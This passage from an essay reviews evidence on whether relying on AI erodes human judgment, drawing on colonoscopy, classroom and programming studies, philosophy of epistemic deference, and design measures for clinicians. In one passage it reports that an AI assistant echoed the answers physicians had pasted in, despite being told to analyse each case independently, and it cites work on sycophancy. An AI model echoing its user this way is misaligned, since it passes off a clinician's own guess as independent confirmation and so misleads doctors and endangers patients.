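A longer study also found no decline, although its endoscopists kept using AI. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, by Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, followed a hospital in Yokohama from 2021 to 2023, where half of the endoscopy units had AI. In colonoscopies without AI, endoscopists who had started with high detection rates improved, and those who had started with low rates showed no significant change. An editorial in the same journal, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this the first robust evidence that long-term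 use doesn't deskill endoscopists, but notes that the research team included developers of the AI. The editorial also misdescribes the Polish study, saying that detection fell after AI was withdrawn, especially among less experienced endoscopists. The Polish centres never withdrew the AI, and all of their endoscopists were experienced.

A reply to Okumura and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), points out that endoscopists detected significantly more large adenomas without AI than with it, and more than twice as many invasive cancers. The reply suggests that AI distracts endoscopists by flagging trivial growths. But invasive cancers are usually hard to overlook, so such a large difference could also mean that the two groups of patients weren't as well matched as they seemed. Either way, a steady overall detection rate doesn't guarantee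 that endoscopists have kept every part of the skill.

These studies have the earlier measurements that the radiation oncology study lacked, but they don't establish a lasting loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review from October 2026, treats the Polish result as an early signal. It identified no other direct evidence, though the Norwegian and Japanese results were already out. Although the evidence is still limited, 77% of US physicians in a survey reported by Lenharo (2026) in *Is AI ruining our skills?* were worried about losing skills by relying too much on AI.

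It is also unclear how much of this applies to diagnosis. Finding a polyp mainly requires visual search and sustained attention. An endoscopist uses some judgment in deciding whether a bump is worth removing, but a detection rate doesn't measure that judgment separately.

### Learners who are still forming the skill

Students who are still learning a skill have no earlier mastery to compare against, so researchers compare them with other students. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, and the students practised problems, then took an exam without help. During practice, some students had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had instructions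 from teachers to give hints instead of answers.

Students with GPT Base did 48% better during practice than those with books and notes, and students with GPT Tutor did 127% better. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the study, reports that students who had practised with GPT Base then scored 17% lower on the exam than those who had never had AI. GPT Tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm, but its users only did about as well on the exam as students without AI, with no detectable benefit from their gains during practice.

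A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have thought both versions of the AI had worked very well. The students were misled too. Those who used GPT Base didn't think they had done worse on the exam, and those who used GPT Tutor thought they had done better.

The exam tested whether students could solve the kinds of problem they had just practised, a skill that mostly doesn't involve judgment under uncertainty. They took it in the same session as the practice, so it doesn't show whether the difference lasted. The students with books might have forgotten the material by the next month, or the others might have caught up when they revised.

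Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, found a similar result with programmers. They asked 52 people who already knew Python to learn an unfamiliar library, a collection of ready-made code. About half had an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, and those who had used the assistant averaged 50%, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, which means finding out why code doesn't work. The people with AI finished the programming task about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance.

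Debugging is closer to what the doctor does, because a programmer sees a symptom and has to work out which of several faults caused it. But the quiz questions had definite answers, and the score measures how many each person got right, not whether they knew which answers to doubt. The quiz also came straight after the task.

In Shen and Tamkin's study, people who let the assistant write the code tended to do badly on the quiz, while those who asked it to explain ideas, or questioned it about code it had written, tended to do well. This fits the difference between GPT Base and GPT Tutor, but it is weaker evidence because the researchers didn't assign anyone a way of using the assistant, and the people who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn. Microsoft's *Learning outcomes with GenAI in the classroom* (2025), a review of research on students, likewise locates the danger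 in uses of AI that let students skip the struggle that builds a skill.

Two trials of AI tutors from 2026 had opposite results. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led work with Google's Gemini tutor raised mathematics scores by 0.26 standard deviations. That is more than a typical year's progress, and enough to move an average student past about 60% of students without the tutor. Stronger students gained the most. *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) studied the courses of 30 instructors at a US university. Access to a tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations compared with sections of the same course that had no tutor. This would leave an average student ahead of only about 36% of students without one.

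These two results cannot show why the outcomes differed, because the trials differed in several ways. Teachers led the work in Sierra Leone and may have kept students from simply collecting answers, which would also fit the Turkish results. But the students' ages, the subjects, the tutors and what students would have done otherwise differed too. Neither trial measured judgment under uncertainty. The mathematics scores measure another skill, and a course grade can combine several skills with effort, since it may reflect homework as well as exams.

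Both trials compare AI tutoring with whatever teaching students would otherwise have had. A tutor could do well in that comparison and still leave students dependent on it, if they learned the mathematics but didn't learn to notice when the tutor was wrong.

### Why surveys can't show which causes which

Surveys can reach many more people than a withdrawal test, and several have linked AI use to weaker thinking. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in Britain and found that those who used AI more also reported more cognitive offloading and scored lower on critical thinking. Jolakoski and colleagues note that this association is cross-sectional, meaning that Gerlich measured each person's AI use and thinking at about the same time.

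AI use could have weakened these people's thinking. But people who dislike hard thinking may also be quicker to use AI, which could easily produce the same pattern even if AI had no effect on anyone's thinking. Suppose that 100 people enjoy hard problems and score 70 on a critical thinking test, and 20 of them use AI heavily. Another 100 people dislike hard problems and score 50, and 80 of them use AI heavily.

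The average among heavy users is (20 × 70 + 80 × 50) ÷ 100 = 54. Among everyone else it is (80 × 70 + 20 × 50) ÷ 100 = 66. The survey would find a 12-point gap even though AI had no effect. Age, education and a stressful job could create a gap in the same way. A researcher can adjust only for the factors the survey measured.

Gerlich also argued that offloading explains the link between AI use and critical thinking. To support this, Gerlich tested whether the three measures vary together as they would if AI use led to offloading and offloading weakened thinking. But they could vary in much the same way if weak thinkers offload more and therefore use more AI.

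*The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking* (Lee et al., 2025) collected 936 examples of AI use at work from 319 people in office and professional jobs. They tended to report less critical thinking when they had more confidence in the AI, and more when they had more confidence in themselves. Trusting the AI may have made them think less, or they may have trusted it more on easy tasks, which needed less thought anyway.

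Lee and colleagues measured how much thinking people said they did, not how well they could think. A doctor who says she thinks less about routine cases since she got the AI might be just as able to diagnose them. Gerlich's survey comes closer to measuring a skill, but part of it also relied on self-reports, and people whose judgment has declined may have trouble reporting that accurately.

A survey would be more informative if it followed the same people over time. If, among people who started with equal test scores, heavy AI use predicted a fall in scores the next year, it would be harder to argue that weak thinkers simply prefer AI. AI use still might not be the cause, since losing interest in hard thinking could lead someone first to use more AI and then to do worse on tests.

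### Calibration, suspension and revision

The table sets out the five studies that measured people's unaided work after they had used AI.

| Study | Compared with | Time since using AI | Skill measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues | The same doctors before AI | AI still in use on other days | Finding adenomas |
| Pedersen and colleagues | The same doctors before AI | Months, on average | Finding polyps |
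| Okumura and colleagues | The same doctors over three years | AI still in use in other units | Finding adenomas |
| Bastani and colleagues | Classmates without AI | Same session | Solving mathematics problems |
| Shen and Tamkin | Programmers without AI | Same session | Understanding and debugging code |

The three studies of doctors followed people over time but had no comparison group that never used AI. The two studies of learners had such a group but tested people almost immediately. So none of the five can show that AI caused a lasting loss. Nor did any directly measure whether people's confidence matched their accuracy, whether they withheld judgment when the evidence was poor, or how they changed their minds in response to new evidence.

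A few results come close to showing how well people judge after the AI is taken away. The Turkish students' mistaken impressions of their exams suggest that AI can make people worse at judging how well they are doing, although a general impression of an exam is much cruder than a confidence rating for each answer. In *As Confidence Aligns*, the confidence people picked up from the AI also lasted after its help ended, though perhaps not for weeks.

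Other studies measured effort or memory. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* examines whether people keep trying once the AI is gone. Giving up is different from suspending judgment, though both leave the answer blank. Jolakoski and colleagues also describe an experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues in which 54 adults wrote essays in three sessions over four months. Those who used a chatbot were worse at quoting from their essays immediately afterwards, and their brain activity showed less connectivity while they wrote. Only 18 returned for a session in which they switched conditions. The study didn't establish lasting damage to the brain, though it is sometimes cited as evidence of it.

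Researchers could measure calibration in a colonoscopy trial at little extra cost, because a pathologist usually examines each removed polyp and reports whether it was an adenoma. Before sending the polyp off, the endoscopist could estimate how likely it is to be an adenoma, then look more closely and estimate again. With a few hundred polyps from before, during and after a period of AI use, researchers could see whether her confidence still matched the pathologist's findings and whether her second estimates were still better than her first. To test whether she suspends judgment when she should, they could let her answer "can't tell" and check whether she used that answer mainly for the polyps she would have got wrong.

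## Deciding whether the dependence is a loss

Even if better studies showed that the doctor had become worse at diagnosing alone after three years with the AI, and stayed worse, her hospital would still have to decide whether this matters. Most people can't light a fire without matches, and few think they should practise. Philosophers have good arguments that relying on a source one can't check is often sensible, and some of these arguments get stronger as AI improves.

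### Relying on experts one can't check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig says he believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car keeps stalling because of its carburettor, though he has no evidence of his own for either. He could imagine collecting the evidence for any one such belief, but not for all of them. He still thinks these beliefs are rational, because if you have good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons for a claim, you have good reasons to believe it too. He thinks this holds even if you could never carry out the expert's research or understand the results. If such beliefs were irrational, he argues, people would become less rational as more became known, because each person could check a smaller share of it.

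Hardwig argues, against Kant's advice to think for oneself, that anyone who did so on every topic would end up with crude and untested beliefs. A patient whose doctors disagree shouldn't diagnose herself, even after reading up on her illness. She can raise objections, but only someone with a doctor's training can tell whether they are good ones. If she asks other physicians whether her doctor is competent, she is relying on even more experts.

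Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig describes a physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom wouldn't have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number in it. He concludes that either people can know things without having the evidence, or only the group knows them.

He does accept that a layperson can reasonably refuse to defer to an expert who is lying, is protecting colleagues or stands to gain from the answer. A doctor would have a similar reason to doubt an AI if its manufacturer also sold the scans it recommended. He also thinks a layperson should suspend judgment, when she can, if the best experts disagree.

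Hardwig also says that a chain of trust must end with someone who has the evidence. When a doctor only repeats an AI's output, the patient's chain of trust continues past the doctor to the AI. That may be fine if someone has checked the AI's track record. But the patient probably thinks that the doctor and the AI have each assessed her case, when only the AI has.

### Aids that count as part of the mind

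Hardwig assumes that the expert is someone else. Clark and Chalmers argue in *The extended mind* (1998) that things outside the skull can be part of a person's mind. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down whatever he needs to remember. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in his notebook, as other people look it up in memory. Clark and Chalmers conclude that he believed the museum was at that address even before he looked. Gertler describes a companion argument that a calculator someone always carries and regularly uses may be part of her cognitive processing.

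If the doctor's AI is part of her mind, testing her without it is like testing Otto without his notebook. He would do badly, but only because the examiner had removed part of what he thinks with.

But not every aid qualifies. In Gunn's summary, it must be readily available, portable and relied upon. Otto also trusts his notebook automatically, and it contains only things he once accepted, though Clark and Chalmers weren't sure this last feature was essential. The doctor's AI is more like a colleague than a notebook. It runs on the hospital's computers, its manufacturer can change it overnight, and it reaches conclusions she has never considered. A file of her own notes on past patients would be a better candidate.

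Even if the AI did qualify, the hospital would still need to know how she would manage without it.

### Letting the better judge decide

Preemptionists, such as Linda Zagzebski, go further than Hardwig. They hold that an authority's view should replace a person's own reasons instead of being weighed alongside them. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) sets out a version of this view for AI before rejecting it. The main argument for preemptionism is the track-record argument, which goes back to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. According to this argument, if a source is right more often than you are, you will do best by following it every time, because mixing in your own opinion can only make you less accurate.

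For example, suppose a doctor and an AI each judge whether 1,000 patients have a clot. The AI is right 95% of the time and the doctor 80%, and their mistakes are independent. They will disagree on 230 patients, and the AI will be right in 190 of those cases. If the doctor always defers to the AI, she gets 950 answers right. If she insists on her own view in a random quarter of the disagreements, she corrects about 10 of the AI's mistakes but adds about 48 of her own, and gets about 912 right.

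A study that Microsoft published in October 2026 makes this argument hard to dismiss. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results for a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. On typical emergency department cases, the system was right 80% of the time and physicians were right 47% of the time, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system scored 83%. Physicians scored 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without them.

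The test also covered much of what judgment under uncertainty involves. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), an earlier paper on the same benchmark, explains that the physician or AI must choose which questions to ask, which tests to order and when to commit to a diagnosis. A language model with access to the case supplies the answers. So MAI-DxO outperformed the physicians at a task that included gathering evidence and deciding when to stop, as well as interpreting the findings.

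If the emergency result held on a real ward, a doctor who insisted on working without the AI would misdiagnose 33 more patients in every 100. That many extra errors would be very hard to justify as a way of keeping the doctor's skills in practice. However, the cases were simulated, and EconoTimes points out that the physicians worked individually, without specialist teams, and that the study didn't measure patient outcomes. Microsoft plans to test the system at a Boston hospital. Real conditions may well narrow the gap, but it is large enough that they may not close it.

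The track-record argument assumes that the doctor can't tell in which disagreements she is right, a weakness that better AI doesn't remove. Suppose that in 20 of the 230 disagreements she knows something the AI doesn't, such as that a patient has secretly stopped taking prescribed pills, and she is right in 15 of those 20. If she overrules the AI only in those 20 cases, she corrects 15 mistakes and adds 5, which brings the total correct to 960.

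When the answer is a number, a weighted average of her estimate and the AI's can be best even if she has no special knowledge of the case. In the earlier advice-taking example, the AI's typical error was half the size of hers, and its estimate deserved 80% of the weight. The typical error of that average is about 11% smaller than the AI's own.

### When to withhold deference

Lange objects to preemptionism partly because an AI with an excellent record can seem infallible. The doctor who knows about the pills might say nothing because she assumes the AI has already taken them into account. Lange also thinks AI systems give fewer signs of failure than human experts, who may hesitate or contradict themselves. A doctor who gives up her own reasons for an unexplained label has nothing left to reason from. A system that explains its answers partly avoids this last problem, but explanations can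 mislead too. The wrong answers that people followed in Shaw and Nave's experiments came with explanations.

Lange proposes that people treat an AI's output as one reason among others. In practice, this means that the doctor should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true:

- The question is outside the area in which anyone has validated the system. It might have a good record with adults, for example, when the patient is a child.
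- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making the same error, such as an audit showing that it misses clots after surgery.
- A comparably reliable person or AI disagrees with it.
- She has evidence that it probably didn't consider.

This view is closer to preemptionism than it sounds. On most days none of the four will apply, and the doctor will defer. A preemptionist could also accept much of the list, since an authority on adult medicine needn't be an authority on children. The two views differ more clearly on the last item, which lets the doctor's own reasons count against a source that is usually better than she is.

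Lange argues that this approach helps experts keep their skills, because they must stay active enough to notice the exceptions. That gives them a reason to stay active, but they may not do so. Bainbridge's plant operators also had to watch for exceptions, and she doubted that anyone could do it for long. The list is more useful for deciding what to test. If the doctor no longer notices that a patient is unlike those on whom the AI has a track record, or that the notes omit something important, she has lost abilities that made it reasonable for her to defer.

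By Lange's standard, few current systems deserve this kind of deference. A system would need sustained accuracy in its own area, continuing checks on its reliability, and ways for users to detect when it goes wrong. Lange thinks some narrow medical imaging systems come close. MAI-DxO's scores are evidence of accuracy on simulated cases, but a hospital would have to supply the rest.

Even a doctor who is good at catching mistakes should sometimes keep quiet. Let a be the share of cases that the AI gets right, c the share of its wrong suggestions that she rejects, and f the share of its right suggestions that she rejects. Suppose that whenever she rejects a wrong suggestion she finds the right diagnosis, and whenever she rejects a right one she ends up with a wrong diagnosis. Her rejections then help on balance only if c(1 − a) is greater than fa, which means:

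a < c ÷ (c + f)

A doctor who rejects 60% of an AI's wrong suggestions and 6% of its right ones improves on the AI's accuracy only if it is right less than about 91% of the time. In 1,000 cases with an AI that is right 80% of the time, she corrects 120 mistakes and adds 48. If that AI is replaced by one that is right 95% of the time, she corrects 30 and adds 57, so the same skill would now harm her patients overall.

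The calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad, but a missed clot can be far worse than an unnecessary scan. She can also reject a suggestion by ordering another test, which often does little harm if the AI was right. So her skill is still useful when the AI is very accurate, but mostly for deciding when to look again.

### Knowing that and understanding why

People can safely use Pythagoras's theorem without being able to prove it. Hila (2024), in *The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models*, distinguishes between learning a truth from a reliable source and understanding why it is true, and both matter. Nobody has time to understand everything, so commuters trust engineers to build bridges properly, and engineers trust equations that others worked out. But Hila thinks this works only if people apply the highest standards in their own field and check that their sources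 are reliable elsewhere. If professionals stop doing so, everyone else will be relying on people who have taken claims on trust without checking them.

On this view, the doctor may accept a blood result from the laboratory on trust, but not a diagnosis from the AI, because diagnosis is her field. Hardwig's physicists are a problem for this rule, since they relied on each other within a single paper. Fields also change, and if diagnosis becomes as automatic as blood chemistry, the doctor's field might become choosing a treatment with the patient. Hila's argument does show that somebody has to understand diagnosis well enough to improve it and to notice when the standards are wrong, but a smaller group of specialists could do this, as long as they keep learning.

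Hila's further claim that language models can only pass on knowledge people have already established is out of date, because AI systems have since proved new theorems. But the distinction between knowing that something is true and understanding why still applies. After a computer has checked an AI's proof, a mathematician may know that the theorem is true and still have no idea why.

A patient who needs a blood thinner may not care whether her doctor understands the diagnosis, as long as it is right. The doctor's understanding matters when the patient asks whether she can stop the drug before an operation, or when her next symptoms don't fit the diagnosis.

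### Degrees of autonomy

*Infringements of AI on Epistemic Autonomy* (Bracker and van Woudenberg, 2026) proposes four features of autonomy, each of which comes in degrees. An autonomous person figures things out herself, trusts others for good reasons, forms beliefs without bypassing her own abilities, and believes conscientiously. The paper rejects the idea that she must work everything out for herself. The doctor could therefore become less autonomous in the first respect, by working out fewer diagnoses herself, and more autonomous in the second, by being more careful about which sources she trusts.

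Bracker and van Woudenberg compare two users of Grammarly, a program that corrects writing. A nine-year-old has minimal autonomy when she uses it, while a professional editor keeps a high degree of autonomy, presumably because she can judge each correction. A hospital therefore can't classify an AI system as safe or harmful for autonomy without asking who will use it. The hospital may have to ask again later, since someone who starts like the editor could become more like the child.

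They also describe "autonomy self-deception", in which people believe they are still competent while becoming dependent. The Turkish students who practised with GPT Base and didn't think they had done worse on the exam may be a mild example. This false confidence can be more dangerous than the dependence. If the AI crashes, a doctor who knows she can't read a scan alone will call a radiologist, but one who wrongly thinks she can may read it herself. An examiner should therefore ask the doctor to predict her unaided score before measuring it. If she expects 80% and gets 60%, her overconfidence is a problem even if the hospital has decided that 60% is acceptable.

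### Which skills to keep

Nobody can keep every skill, so people and schools need a way to choose which to keep. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes keeping those that make up individual or collective autonomy. These are the general abilities people need to make informed decisions throughout their lives, the skills communities need to make democratic decisions, and abilities that AI can't simulate, which it says include moral thinking. On this view, using a robot vacuum cleaner or a pocket calculator is fine, but relying on a language model to choose whom to date is not.

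The proposal rests on four arguments: people can become unhealthily dependent on AI, an electromagnetic pulse could suddenly take AI away by destroying electronics, autonomy is valuable in itself, and people have a right to an open future. The last argument probably applies most clearly to children, since a child who never learns to weigh options will have fewer ways of life to choose from.

The argument about the pulse seems to rule out too much, because a pulse would also destroy the calculators that the approach allows. It supports keeping whatever skills people would need in an emergency, which might include arithmetic and first aid. The argument from autonomy fits the proposal better, since it explains why choosing a partner differs from vacuuming. Ferdman's concern about AI taking over planning and deciding together also supports this argument.

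It is also debatable whether AI can simulate moral thinking, but people may hand moral questions to it either way. In *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026), participants changed their minds about everyday moral dilemmas as much after advice from a language model as after advice from a human, even though they rated the human advisers as more trustworthy. Advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, although absurd reasons may have made advice less persuasive. If people often take moral advice this way, they could lose practice at moral thinking whether or not the AI is good at it.

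The list leaves out most professional skills. Hardly anyone needs to diagnose blood clots to run their own life, so the doctor could lose that ability and remain fully autonomous outside work. Her main reason to keep it is that her patients depend on her. Schools could reasonably use the fundamental skills approach to decide what every child should learn, but a hospital needs to consider what would happen to its patients if its doctors lost a skill.

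### Four cases

These arguments suggest five questions about any case of dependence. The table applies them to an adult who uses a calculator for everyday sums, the doctor's diagnosis, a student's first academic essay, and a citizen who asks an AI how to vote.

| Question | Calculator | Diagnosis | First essay | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can the person tell when the source fails? | Usually, with a rough estimate | Sometimes | Rarely, as a beginner | On some facts, and better on her own values |
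| Will it stay available? | Almost always | Not during a crash | Usually, but perhaps not in an exam | Probably, but its owner could change its answers |
| Who answers for the decision? | The person using the result | The doctor, to the patient and family | The student | Each voter for her own vote |
| Is understanding part of the point? | Rarely | Partly | Almost entirely | Yes |
| Does a group need independent views? | No | Sometimes, as with a second opinion | For a class discussion, yes | Yes |

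The adult loses little by forgetting how to do long multiplication. If she multiplies 48 by 21 and the calculator shows 10,080, she can notice that 50 times 20 is 1,000 and that she must have mistyped. She should keep the ability to estimate, which is much easier to maintain. The answers would be different for a child in an arithmetic lesson, because the purpose of the exercise is to learn how multiplication works.

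The doctor could in principle make the same trade and stop drawing up her own list of diagnoses while keeping the ability to notice when the AI's list is wrong. But checking a diagnosis takes much more knowledge than checking a sum. The students whom Jones and colleagues tested could recognise false arguments only on questions they had been very sure about. If the same is true of doctors, one who can no longer diagnose will also struggle to spot mistakes. Until her hospital has tested both skills, it shouldn't assume that she can spot the AI's mistakes without being able to diagnose.

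How much her loss matters also depends on the AI. Losing the ability to catch its mistakes would be serious if the system is right 80% of the time. If it is almost never wrong and has a reliable backup and specialists who monitor it, she might reasonably spend her time on something else. But someone would still have to answer to the family when it failed, and she couldn't honestly tell them she had checked the diagnosis if she was no longer able to.

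The loss is clearest when a student has an AI write her essay. A beginner's essay on the causes of the First World War has little value except as practice, and she misses the practice. Asking for help with the wording can have a similar effect. *Epistemic Autonomy & LLM-Enhanced Deliberation* (2026) warns that someone talking to a language model may accept its phrasing too early as what she really meant. A student with a half-formed idea is especially likely to do this, because she has no settled view to compare the phrasing with. But the same conversation could also help her consider more reasons and find out what she thinks. An experienced historian who asks an AI to draft a routine summary loses much less, because she already knows how to write one.

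A voter who asks an AI what a proposed law would do is relying on an expert, much as Hardwig recommends. If she asks it how to vote, she is also relying on it to judge what she wants, and a record of accuracy on factual questions would not show that it gets this right.

Voting also works partly by combining many people's judgments. Suppose that 101 people vote on a factual question with two possible answers, such as whether a new road would reduce traffic. If each has a 60% chance of being right and they judge independently, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. This follows from a theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Now suppose they all copy an AI that is right 90% of the time. Each voter is more accurate, but the majority is now right only 90% of the time, because every voter is wrong whenever the AI is.

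Real voters are far from independent, since they read the same newspapers and listen to the same parties, so they might lose less than this by relying on the AI. Small groups also gain less from independence. If three doctors each have an 80% chance of being right about a clot, their majority vote will be right about 90% of the time, and they would do better to copy an AI that is right 95% of the time.

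## Using AI in ways that keep judgment in practice

A hospital that wants its doctors to keep their diagnostic skills has to give them practice, preferably without losing the accuracy the AI adds. It can change what a doctor does before she sees the AI's answer, what the answer contains, whether the AI gives an answer at all, and how the ward organises its work. Researchers have tested several of these measures, but mostly by counting mistakes in the same session, and few have checked what people can do alone weeks later.

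### Writing down an estimate first

The easiest measure is for the doctor to write down her diagnosis and how sure she is before she opens the AI's list. She then records her final diagnosis and, if she changed her mind, why. For the breathless woman, she might write "clot, 50%", see that the AI ranks pneumonia first because of a shadow on the X-ray, and change her entry to "pneumonia, 60%, I missed the shadow". This gives her practice in framing the question, estimating and stating her confidence, which she would otherwise leave to the AI. She should also be able to write "can't say yet", since Marcoccia and colleagues found that people with AI almost stop giving that answer.

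In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 70 US physicians to see a customised GPT-4's opinion either before or after giving their own answers on written cases. Physicians who answered first scored 75% on their own and 82% after consulting the AI. Those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 85%. The three-point gap could be due to chance, but on the final diagnosis and next steps, the physicians who saw the AI's opinion first did about 9 points better. Answering first also took about a minute longer per case, or a minute and a half among physicians who followed the instructions exactly.

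Estimating first may reduce accuracy somewhat and take more time. Each physician took part for only an hour, which is too short to show whether the habit preserves skill, though it probably helps if people lose skills through lack of practice.

The trial also showed how the procedure can go wrong. Physicians pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and its suggestions seemed to follow those answers even though it had instructions to analyse the case independently first. A doctor who wrongly suspects a clot could then take the AI's agreement as confirmation when the AI is partly repeating the doctor's own answer. *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* describes the same danger and suggests, as an untested idea, recording both judgments before sharing either. A hospital could do this by hiding the doctor's entry from the AI until the AI has produced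 its list.

First estimates also let a hospital count how often the AI leads clinicians to change a right answer to a wrong one. *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology* reports that this was rare on difficult kidney cases. Clinicians with AI included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time, compared with 37.2% for those without it.

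### Adding friction

Requiring a first estimate is a form of cognitive forcing, which makes people stop and think before they accept an answer. *AI Watchdog* (2026) summarises earlier research in which forcing reduced uncritical acceptance more reliably than explanations did, at least in one-off decisions. But it also cites a study of 373 people judging the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent, in which three kinds of forcing all failed. The failure was particularly marked among people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, who may need help most.

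How much an interruption reduces overreliance on AI depends on what people are asked to do during it. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people writing tasks in which an AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify the plan's hidden assumptions, some had to say how the result would change if a step were different, some did both, and some did neither. Looking for assumptions reduced overreliance the most and didn't make the work feel harder. Adding the exercise about changing a step didn't help further and may have done harm.

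People nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the interruptions that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. A hospital that chose between prompts by surveying its doctors could therefore easily pick the less effective one. A medical version of the more effective prompt would be "What is the AI assuming about this patient?", and the answer might be that she has been taking her pills. Whether this prompt works as well for diagnosis as for writing is unknown.

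Doctors can click through any of these prompts without thinking. A doctor who has to give a reason 40 times a day will soon just type "agree", much as Bainbridge's operators could log numbers without noticing them. The warning signs are entries completed in a few seconds, identical wording, and a confidence of 70% for every patient. Adding more prompts would probably make this worse. It would be better to prompt doctors on one case in ten, picked at random, and give them enough time to answer properly.

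### Changing what the answer shows

An AI could help the doctor decide when to check its work by giving a confidence level with each answer. For this to work, its confidence must be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, a property that UC Irvine's *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) calls metacognitive sensitivity. In people, the same property is called resolution.

Suppose an AI gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and a doctor has time to recheck 100. If it shows 95% confidence on every case, it is perfectly calibrated, but she has to choose cases at random, and her sample will include about 5 of its 50 mistakes. Now suppose it shows 60% confidence on 100 cases and gets 60 of them right, and shows 99% on the other 900 and gets 890 right. Its overall accuracy is the same, but if she rechecks the 100 doubtful cases, her sample will include 40 of the mistakes. She still has to recognise them, so varying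 the confidence levels protects her ability to decide when to look again only if she also keeps enough medical knowledge to see what is wrong.

*Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites research in which phrases like "I'm not sure, but" made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers, though the effect depended on the exact phrase. If the AI began every answer that way, doctors would presumably stop noticing the phrase.

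Explanations are less dependable, and according to *AI Watchdog*, they can make people more likely to accept wrong recommendations. In five studies with 731 people, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. Sources probably also help only when they are easy to check. A link to the exact line of a patient's blood results takes seconds to check, while a reference to a 40-page guideline takes much longer and mainly makes the answer look well supported.

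The kind of explanation an AI gives also matters. *New UMUAI Paper* (CG3HCI, 2025) describes an experiment in which 288 people decided on loan applications with an AI's help. Cau (2025) reports that explanations listing the features behind a prediction didn't make people more accurate. Counterfactual explanations, which describe what would have to be different for the prediction to change, improved accuracy, even though people found them harder to understand. But they did so partly by making people rely on the AI more when it was right, so they may not have helped people catch its mistakes.

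The AI could also give the doctor rival answers to weigh, such as the best case for a clot beside the best case for pneumonia. Asking several AIs is a less reliable way to get rival answers, because they may all make the same mistake. The quiz teams discussed earlier gave up right answers more often when two AIs were wrong together. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) measured whether people felt pressure to conform when several AIs advised them on 50 predictions.

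### Whether showing uncertainty is enough

A 2025 exchange in *Philosophy & Technology* concerned how much such displays can do. Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) argue in *Autonomy by Design* that people who use AI lack the warning signs that other tools give when they are failing. Radiology staff who see a patient breathe during an MRI scan know that the image will be poor. A diagnostic AI usually gives no such sign, so its users can't tell when to stop and think.

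Buijsman and colleagues propose software that could warn doctors when a patient is unlike those in the AI's training data, or when the software finds a fact that the AI ignored. They illustrate the second kind of warning with NarxCare, a system that estimates whether patients asking for opioids may be addicted. NarxCare can count painkillers that a patient bought for a pet, so a useful warning would be that a vet had prescribed them. Buijsman and colleagues acknowledge that they have no empirical evidence yet that such warnings help.

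The philosopher Sass replied that better explanations and better estimates of the AI's uncertainty, together with professional training, could help people judge when an output needs scrutiny. In *The Role of Digital Literacy in Maintaining Autonomy in AI Decision-Support* (2025), Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez agreed that this would help but thought it left too much to the user. Drivers of partly self-driving cars tend to stop paying attention because the car rarely errs, and then react slowly when it does. Doctors might likewise stop paying attention to uncertainty warnings, especially if there were too many or the hospital rewarded speed. The paper says it is an open question whether training could prevent this.

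They suggest changing what the AI does instead. It could decide the cases where its confidence is high and pass the rest to people, or explore several possibilities without recommending one. They seem right that a display can't preserve competence by itself, since a warning is useless to a doctor who has no time to act on it or no longer knows what to look for.

But with this filter, nobody in the example above would look at the 900 cases the AI was sure about, including the 10 it got wrong. The doctor would also see only unusual patients and could lose her sense of how common ordinary illnesses are. Giving her a random sample of the confident cases as well would reduce both problems.

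### Asking questions instead of answering them

An AI could also withhold its answer and help the doctor reach her own. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar approach with a fact-checking system and 961 US adults. One group received the system's verdict on a claim, with supporting evidence. A second used a hybrid mode, choosing what to investigate while the system guided them through the evidence. A third searched on their own, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, participants judged claims they had not seen before, without help.

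| Group | Correct just after the session | Correct on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| AI verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| AI guidance | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own search | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

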